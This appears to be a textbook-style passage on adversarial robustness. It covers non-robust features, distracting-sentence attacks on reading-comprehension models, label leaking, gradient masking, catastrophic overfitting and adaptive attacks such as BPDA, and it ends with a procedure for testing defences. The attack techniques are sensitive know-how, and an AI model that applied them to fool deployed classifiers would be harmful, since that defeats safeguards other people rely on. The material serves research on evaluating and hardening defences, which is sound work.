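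Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see. Their definition of a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ] > 0

and it is robustly useful if

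average over (x, y) of [ minimum over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

For example, suppose an image has 784 faint values that average 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each value alone is weak evidence of the class, but their sum averages 7.84 or −7.84 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so its sign gives the correct class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who changes each value by 0.02 toward the other class shifts the sum by 15.68, and its sign then gives the wrong class 99.7% of the time. Unlike the faint background in the earlier example, which had nothing to do with the label, these values together are excellent evidence that a person would miss. Using their sum lowers the loss, so ordinary training favors a model that uses it.

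To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "take the next class in the list", which turns every bird into a "cat".
3. Alter the image very slightly so that the classifier outputs the target class.
4. Replace the image's correct label with the target class.
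5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these altered images, with ordinary training.
6. Test the new classifier on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The pictures in the new training set look wrongly labelled to a person, but the new classifiers did well on the real test images. The experiment also included a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
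|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a classifier that learned only from visible shapes would call every bird a cat and get almost every test image wrong. The new classifier can recognise real cats only if the perturbations towards "cat" contain something that real cats also have, and are not just meaningless quirks of the first classifier.

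This may also explain why adversarial examples often fool several networks. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar patterns, so a change to those patterns affects them all. Consistent with this, the first classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

### Replies and a test from 2026

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. With random targets, visible features are initially unrelated to the new labels, and the attack can shift them slightly towards the target. The fixed rule largely avoids this problem because the visible features point to the wrong answer and a small change can't reverse them.

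Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier was copying the first one through its labels, and showed that models can also learn from other kinds of mislabelled data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the comparison but noted that copying helps on real images only if the copied patterns predict real labels. They gave the example of a mediocre classifier that labels green pictures "frog". A second model trained on its labels will also associate green with frogs, and will be right fairly often because many frog pictures are green.

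The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that fool one network but rarely fool others. Each step of his attack moved the image towards the target class for the network under attack, while keeping ten other networks of the same design on the correct answer. With changes of up to 8/255, the attack fooled its intended network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave the same wrong answer on only 0.8% of these examples, compared with 52.1% of ordinary PGD examples.

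Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The table's last column gives the share of test images for which the new classifier followed the visible shape and answered with the next class in the list.

| Altered images made with | Correct class | Next class in the list |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new classifier learned essentially nothing about the real classes from Nakkiran's perturbations. These perturbations are bugs in the sense that they exploit peculiarities of one trained network. Even with PGD, the new classifier's predictions matched the visible shape more often than the hidden patterns. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite for their own data, as does Nakkiran for a second version of the test, which limits the straight-line distance (33.2% correct, 27.3% next class). How much a model relies on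 hidden patterns rather than the visible shape therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack.

He also built a task in which the vulnerability can't come from useful hidden patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand very large perturbations. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

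Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial examples can have other causes. Their main claim is that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as models also use fragile patterns that predict well. The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The remaining question is how common each kind of adversarial example is.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure this. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. When they used adversarial examples built to leave other networks unaffected, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

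Next, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output on each image before and after an attack. A score of 1 means the attack moved this output about as far as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, so the attack probably exploited a bug in one network. The table gives the share of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

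| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploit bugs, while attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 almost always change patterns that the copies share. At 32/255, the adversarially trained network fails mainly because attacks change shared patterns. Tramèr and colleagues warn that changes of this size may alter the correct class itself, so some of the answers counted as failures may be correct.

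Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the parameters change slightly. It cut the share of bug-like examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under that attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy at 8/255 was still below 1%. Changing the shared patterns required an average change of 0.013 per pixel value with or without this method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. These results support the claim that removing bugs leaves most of the vulnerability in place.

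The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to data augmentation. When the team applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from training to attacked images, the network still assigned the target class to 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples. It assigned the target class to only 3.9% of the examples designed to leave other networks unaffected, and the original class to 85.7% of them.

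These results come from ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so the proportions may be very different for larger models or for text. The score also assumes that copies with the same design and training data have useful patterns in common, not mistakes. The relabelling results make that assumption reasonable but don't confirm it for each image.

### What counts as a defect?

The kind of bug Nakkiran describes is a defect by almost any standard. It doesn't help the model with anything, and another training run might not produce it. Better training or more accurate labels could remove it.

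Relying on a useful non-robust feature is a defect only relative to what people wanted from the model. Training rewarded that reliance, and it makes the model more accurate on unaltered images from the same source. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon. Their remedy is to train models using human assumptions about which changes matter, as adversarial training does by penalising reliance on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

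The Potemkin reading sets the highest standard because it compares the model with the concept itself. A classifier that recognises frogs by their green backgrounds fails that standard even if nobody ever attacks it. In practice, relying on the background does no harm in a fixed collection where nearly all the pictures with green backgrounds show frogs, but it causes errors when the classifier receives a picture of a horse in a meadow.

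All three standards are compatible with the inference from the panda. The relabelling experiment shows that the features a model uses can be informative even though they differ from the ones people use.

### Distracting sentences

Finding out what an image model relies on takes elaborate experiments, but researchers studying text models can start from a guess and design an attack to test it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that question-answering models mostly looked for sentences that shared words with the question. They tested this on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers are passages from those paragraphs.

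Changing even one word of a paragraph can change its meaning, so Jia and Liang left the original text unchanged and added a sentence at the end. Their program swapped names, numbers and adjectives in the question, made up an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The program then tried the remaining sentences on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

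Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For a single BiDAF model, a widely used system at the time, it fell from 75.5 to 34.3. A sentence chosen at random, without querying the model, still reduced BiDAF's score to 45.7. Another version of the attack searched for any ten words, grammatical or not, and reduced the score to 4.8.

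To check the first condition of the inference, Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled a model and found only one that could pass for an answer to the question. People's score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random added sentence, and to 79.5 under the full attack. Ordinary mistakes inflate the second drop because it is based on the worst result from up to five groups of people. The added sentence was the source of 96.6% of the models' wrong answers, compared with 27.3% of people's.

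The models' successes also fit the suspected cause. One BiDAF system was right more often when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The team predicted the failure from a specific hypothesis, so this is stronger evidence about what the model relies on than a misclassified panda is.

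Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. These models treated two sentences with different meanings as equivalent, like the networks that kept calling a digit a 3 after it had become a 5. Image classifiers usually fail in the opposite way, by reacting to a change that doesn't matter.

The team then trained a BiDAF model from scratch on the original questions and versions with an automatically generated distracting sentence. They tested it on the original attack and on a modified one that put the sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

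| Test | Original training | With distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Original attack | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered almost 36 points on the original attack and 5 on the modified one. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The distracting sentences were a static adversarial set, because regenerating them as the model changed would have been impractical. The model could do well on them without getting better at identifying which sentence answered the question.

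### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model can fail on hard examples simply because its training data included nothing like them. In that case, training it on a few such examples should help. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) test for this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They take a trained model and train it a little further on a small part of a challenge set, which is a collection of examples built to be difficult. They then measure its accuracy on the rest of the challenge set and on the original test set.

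| Outcome | Challenge set | Original test set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap closes | Unchanged | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | This type of model has a weakness |
| 3 | May improve | Gets worse | The two datasets conflict in some way |

Liu and colleagues applied the test to five challenge sets for natural language inference, the same task as in Adversarial NLI. Two sets add an irrelevant phrase to the statement, "and true is true" or "and false is not true". After training on 100 of these examples, the ESIM model closed more than 90% of the gap and kept its original accuracy (outcome 1). Those examples amount to less than 0.03% of its original training data, so the models had probably just never seen such phrases.

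The set with misspelled words gave outcome 2, since fine-tuning hardly helped, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters. A set with very long passages gave the same outcome, but ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, so it hardly counts as a serious weakness.

The numerical reasoning set gave outcome 3. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples but lost accuracy on the original test. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score above 80% on this set. For example, 35% of its statements contain "more than" or "less than", and the correct label for 95% of those is "neutral". Similarly, training BiDAF on 400 examples with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences closed over 60% of its gap but lowered its score on the original test. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model exploited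 the fixed position of the added sentence.

The test is informative and takes little effort, but its results are easy to over-interpret. Jia and Liang's retrained model closed 87% of the gap on the original attack and lost less than one point on unaltered paragraphs, which looks like outcome 1. But the model was still vulnerable to the modified attack. A model that recovers after seeing "and true is true" may also have learned only to ignore that phrase. Closing the gap is good evidence that the training data lacked variety only if the model also handles hard examples built in a different way.

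Outcome 3 is ambiguous too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on challenge examples alone, while Jia and Liang mixed theirs with the original data and saw almost no drop in performance. Part of the damage may therefore come from the training procedure rather than a conflict between the datasets. Liu and colleagues also warn that a set with mostly one correct label is uninformative, since a model can learn to give that label every time.

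A later experiment also gave outcome 3. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation, with 100 to 300 altered examples, to RoBERTa models that judge statements against a table. Accuracy improved on the difficult altered examples but fell on the original test sets, although a model that had learned the task should have handled both. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) argues that the 2019 analysis of question answering was too limited and proposes improvements to the method for that task.

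## Why must a trained defence be tested on attacks it has not seen?

Jia and Liang's retrained reading model did well on the attack it was trained on but much worse on a slightly modified one. Adversarially trained image classifiers can fail in the same way, sometimes much more severely. A test can reveal different failures depending on whether the tester holds out the images, the attack method or the type of perturbation.

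### New images, same attack

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, using ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. During training, they measured the network's error on test images under the same attack. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after pass 100, when they first reduced the size of the training steps, and then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The network had become better at resisting the same attack on training images and worse on new ones. This is the same robust overfitting as in Cevher's example.

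Testing only on clean data would not have revealed the problem, because the clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The error under attack also rose after reaching its lowest point in training on CIFAR-100 (from 71.9% to 78.6%) and on SVHN (from 39.0% to 45.6%), where the rise began even earlier. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered its best error under attack to 41.8% and its final error to 48.8%, which still left a gap of seven points.

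The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on attacked validation images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation. The version they selected for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, misclassified 46.9% of the attacked test images. Selecting the version with the test images themselves, which would make the test unfair, gave an error of 46.7%.

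Early stopping also explains some of the progress that earlier work reported. TRADES, a training method that balances clean error against error under attack, had a published error under attack of 43.4%, which researchers generally saw as a substantial improvement on PGD training. With the same network design and test attack, plain PGD training reached 42.3% at its best point. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from comparing TRADES at its best point with PGD training at its end.

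Data augmentation is a standard way to reduce memorisation, so the team also tried adding several forms of it to PGD training.

| Remedy (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Error under attack at the end | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| MixUp | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |

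Neither Cutout nor MixUp did better than early stopping, and combining them with early stopping added almost nothing. The extra images, drawn from a pool of 500,000 photographs, lowered the best error considerably. But the test error then varied by almost ten points during training, even after the training error had levelled off, so a developer would still need validation images to choose a good version of the network. These results suggest that the network needed different images more than variations on the ones it had.

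### New attack, same perturbation set

A model trained on a one-step attack can get misleadingly high scores against that attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with FGSM examples. The network was more accurate on FGSM photographs (86% to 89%, depending on ε) than on unaltered ones (76.6%).

Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. The pattern is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack used the correct label, but misclassifies it when the attack didn't. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks and with one-step attacks that didn't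 use the correct label. They recommend replacing the correct label with the model's own prediction when testing a model with a one-step attack.

The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 also leaked labels, 79 of the 10,000 in the test set at ε = 0.3. FGSM caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, so the score looked plausible and nobody noticed.

One-step training is still unsafe when the attack doesn't use the correct label. For their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives accuracy with changes of up to 16/255.

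| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Both attacks have the same aim and limit, and differ only in how they search. The defence gave almost no protection against the attack that searches better.

### How a network can mask its gradients

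Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can reach a low loss on a one-step attack in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss can curve near each image so that the gradient there is a poor guide to the harmful changes. Training on one-step examples rewards both equally, because it measures the loss only at the image the attack produces.

Suppose an image can move a distance t in one direction, with t between −0.3 and 0.3, and the model's margin (positive when its answer is right) is

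m(t) = 1 − 60 · t · (0.3 − t)

The margin is 1 at the original image (t = 0) and falls as t rises. FGSM therefore increases t by the full 0.3, where the margin is 1 again and the model classifies the image correctly. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches a margin of 0.25 after one step and −0.2 after two, so the model misclassifies the image. The model is wrong for every t between about 0.07 and 0.23, but FGSM skips this range in both training and testing.

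Tramèr and colleagues looked for such masking in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. This table gives error rates for changes of up to 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, as in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One-step images made for another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
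| A random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

A random move followed by one gradient step raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack also caused more errors than two gradient steps, so for this network the gradient at the original image was less useful to an attacker than a random direction. Images made for Inception v4, without any information about the trained network, also caused more errors than the attack that used the trained network's own gradient.

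One-step images made from the network's gradients were also weaker against undefended networks, so the network hadn't just learned to recognise its training attack. These images caused an error of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images made from the ordinary Inception v3. The loss wasn't flat around the images either. The average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in a direction that didn't help the attack.

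Adding a random move to the training attack doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their randomised one-step attack until it classified more than 90% of the attacked images correctly, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 18.0%.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a different random start can make one-step training work. They added noise drawn uniformly from the whole perturbation set, took one FGSM step and clipped the result. The next table shows how much the details matter on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

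| Start of the training attack | Step size | Unaltered images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The four networks are almost equally accurate on unaltered images, but two of them have no robustness. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. An FGSM test can miss this completely. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, for example, scored 95.1% on FGSM images but 0.0% under PGD.

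Wong and colleagues suggest that training fails when the network is trained only on perturbations at the edge of the permitted range. This happens in the example with m(t). From a random start with a step of 0.3, about a quarter of the training examples land in the gap where the model is wrong, so training can correct it. With a step of 0.6, every example ends up at exactly −0.3 or 0.3, so none land in the gap.

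Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it shrinks the average perturbation, and the gradient is more reliable over shorter distances. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead credits the ability to recover from a collapse. In its experiments, models trained without a random start stayed robust if training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began.

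A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that, with a limit of 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under strong PGD, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

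A developer can detect the collapse with little computation by periodically running PGD on a small batch of training images. That check won't detect robust overfitting, which appears only on new images. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step to 7/255, one-step training no longer collapsed, but its test error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training. A developer who uses one-step training therefore has to test the model on images and an attack method that were not used in training.

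Despite these failures, training on a weak attack can produce a robust model, though the attack used for testing still needs to be strong. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network classified 88.77% of images correctly under PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 89.90% for their PGD-trained network.

### New types of perturbation

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test that measures protection against other kinds of change. It has six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. One limits the total change over all pixels, another warps the image, and a third alters its compressed JPEG version. The other three add fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise.

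In each case, an algorithm adjusts the alteration to fool the network. For snow, it chooses the brightness and direction of the flakes. Light snow adjusted this way exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow.

The attacks differ in strength, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with one trained specifically for the attack in question. A model's score is

100 × (sum of its accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on this attack achieves)

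A score of 50 means the model has half the accuracy that specialised training would provide. Testing at six strengths matters because a model that withstands slight warping may fail when the warping is stronger. The team trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows some of them, with ε on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on pixel attack | Average score on six held-out attacks |
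|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Pixel changes, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Pixel changes, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Pixel changes, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Pixel changes, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Limited straight-line distance | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on pixel changes clearly helped against the held-out attacks, but only up to a point. Between ε = 4 and ε = 32, the score on the pixel attack rose by 16 points while the average on the held-out attacks fell by more than 10. Lower accuracy on unaltered images probably explains only part of the fall, because that accuracy dropped by about a sixth while the held-out average dropped by a quarter. Someone who tested only with pixel attacks would have concluded that the model was much more robust at ε = 32 than at ε = 4.

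Limiting the straight-line distance gave better protection than limiting the change per pixel. Training on both types of perturbation together took twice as much computation but raised the held-out average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

Random augmentation also helped a little. AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered versions of an image, raised the held-out average of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. The score against snow rose from 11.9 to 24.7, but the score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8. Every adversarially trained model in the table has a higher held-out average than AugMix, but adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

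### Does this count against a defence that promised less?

If a developer claims only that a model is robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255, that claim can still be true when the model fails the snow attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) test other people's defences within the limits the developers set, so that a successful attack shows the original claim was wrong. They note that it is often easy to fool a model by exceeding those limits.

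The failure does matter to anyone deciding whether to use the model. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. Such advertisers can make changes outside the perturbation set in the developer's paper. A failure also matters when the training has made the model worse in another respect. For example, MNIST networks trained against pixel attacks scored 1.20% under rotations and shifts, while undefended networks scored 26.02%. It is fair to report this as a drawback of the defence even if the developer never promised protection against rotation.

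### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

Adversarial images made for one model are usually weaker against another, so testing every defence on the same stored images can overstate its robustness. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that one defence had an accuracy of 70.13% on PGD images made for another adversarially trained network, but 44.83% on PGD images made for the defended network itself.

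A 2017 competition had a similar weakness. Participants submitted attacks that could not query the defences, and the organisers ranked the defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks. The winning defence averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% on some attacks. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the lower figure is a better guide to security.

The runner-up, which averaged 92.4%, randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with adversarial examples from several other models. The following year, Athalye and colleagues attacked the resizing and padding defence with a method designed for it and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The two figures may not be for exactly the same system, but the average over attacks designed without knowledge of the defence was a poor guide to its robustness.

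That result was part of a larger study, in which Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design prevents an attacker from getting a useful gradient. The team's new attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to 0%, one to 5% and one to 9%. The last kept 55%, which the team counts as a partial break. Three of the seven were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences alone.

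A defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixel values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change in the pixel has no effect on the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD started from the original image returns it unchanged. The tester then reports the clean accuracy as robust accuracy. But an attacker can still change the classifier's input by moving the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

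To get around this, the attacker keeps the rounding when running the network forwards but treats it as having no effect when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It works because the rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. Against a defence that alters each image at random, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random alterations. Mucsányi and colleagues list a third kind of obfuscation, in which the defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, making the gradient extremely small or large. To avoid this, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the search no longer passes through the repeated steps.

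These attacks are called adaptive because the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. In the original papers, the developers had also claimed that their defences withstood adaptive attacks, which shows how easily developers can fail to break their own work. A developer has to rule out every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that succeeds.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Cascade adversarial training makes adversarial examples with one model, adds them to the training data of a second, and trains the second with one-step attacks. It kept only 15% accuracy, even with changes limited to 0.015. This weaker result fits the general problem with training on examples made for another model,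 though the one-step attacks may also have contributed.

### Checking for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* checks its own defence for them, with the following results.

| What should happen if gradients are useful | Accuracy of the defence |
|---|---|
| Many steps do more damage than one | 76.81% under one step, 44.83% under 40 |
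| Attacking the network itself works better than using images made for another | 44.83% against 70.13% |
| An attack with a very large limit always succeeds | 0% |
| Random search finds no errors that PGD missed | No errors in 100,000 random changes |
| A larger ε causes more errors | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% for ε of 8, 16, 32 and 64 (out of 255) |

The model with the margin m(t) fails the last check because FGSM with a limit of 0.15 lands in the middle of the gap and fools it. FGSM with a limit of 0.3 does not.

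Failing any of the five checks is strong evidence of masking, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that there is none. For instance, random search can find nothing even when a model is easy to attack, as in the linear example with 784 pixels. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their signs may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as sufficient proof, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

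The defence in the table passed all five checks, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.43%, more than five points below the result under 40 steps of PGD, so a further test is worthwhile. AutoAttack is a good minimum because it needs no tuning, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing poor settings, and results from different papers are easier to compare. However, it is the same for every model, so it isn't an adaptive attack. Its makers could not have anticipated every kind of preprocessing or randomness, and a new defence may happen to disrupt the searches it uses. Unless a defence has already failed AutoAttack, it still has to be tested with an attack written specifically for it.

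### A test procedure

A developer who wants to test a trained defence could proceed as follows.

1. State the perturbation set, including the value of ε, and what the attacker knows. Without this, nobody can tell whether a successful attack refutes the claim.
2. Choose the final version of the model with attacked validation images. Then attack that version afresh on test images that played no part in training or selection.
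3. Use more steps and more random starts than in training, and keep adding them until accuracy stops falling. Also try values of ε above and below the training value. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with a single ε became robust only to that value, so they drew a new one for each training image.
4. Check for the five signs of masking, and run AutoAttack and images made for other models.
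5. Write an attack for this particular defence. If the defence contains a step without a useful gradient, replace that step when computing the gradient. If it is random, average over the randomness.
6. Count an image as correct only if every attack within the perturbation set fails on it. Report other types of perturbation separately.

The result is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on those images, because an attack can fail even when a harmful change exists. For small networks, a solver can sometimes calculate how far the bound is from the true value. Wong and colleagues did this for their FGSM-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Accuracy under PGD was 97.53%, and the solver verified 96.8%, so PGD had missed at most about 0.7 points of error. The calculation would have taken too long at ε = 0.3 and was also impractical for networks trained on larger datasets such as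 CIFAR-10.

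## Can the two methods be combined, and what happens to ordinary accuracy?

Developers who use adversarial training usually combine it with data augmentation. Random flips and crops are standard in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and researchers have raised accuracy under attack considerably by adding stronger augmentations and artificially generated images. But adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Robey and colleagues, for example, PGD training lowered it by ten points.

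### Augment first, then attack

The usual way to combine the methods is to alter the image at random and then search for the worst perturbation around the result. Training then minimises

average over (x, y) and random T of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, T(x) + δ, y) ]

where T is a random transformation, such as a crop. The objective takes an average over transformations and a maximum over pixel changes. The model therefore has to do well on typical crops, but it has to withstand every permitted pixel change to each of them.

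The order of augmentation and attack matters. If the program attacks a 32-by-32-pixel image and then uses Cutout to blank out a 20-by-20 square, the square could erase 39% of the perturbation. The attack would have computed the rest for an image that still included the missing part, so the training loss could be far below the true maximum. If the program blanks out the square first, the attack can adapt to what is left and can also change pixels inside the square.

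Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, describes N-FGSM, a fast one-step method, in the same terms. Strong initial noise augments the image, and the gradient step then attacks the noisy version.

Some methods keep the two kinds of change apart. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that attacks the original image and augments a separate copy. Training minimises the loss on the attacked image plus a penalty that grows when the model's outputs for the clean, augmented and attacked versions differ. The team reports better resistance to attacks and to changes in contrast on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images, but the only attack they tested was 20-step PGD.

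### Why augmentation needed weight averaging

Rice and colleagues had found that adding Cutout or MixUp to PGD training did no better than early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a better result by also averaging the network's parameters during training:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Here θ stands for the current parameters and θ′ for their running average, which the team used for testing. They set τ = 0.999, so about 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 updates.

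Averaging helps most when the recent versions of a network are equally good but make different mistakes. With random crops alone, robust overfitting makes each version worse than the last, so the average gets worse too. CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another, prevented that decline. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions of a network from a single CutMix run and found that all three were nearly equally accurate under attack. Yet on 10,000 test images, each version made, on average, 888 errors that the other two did not.

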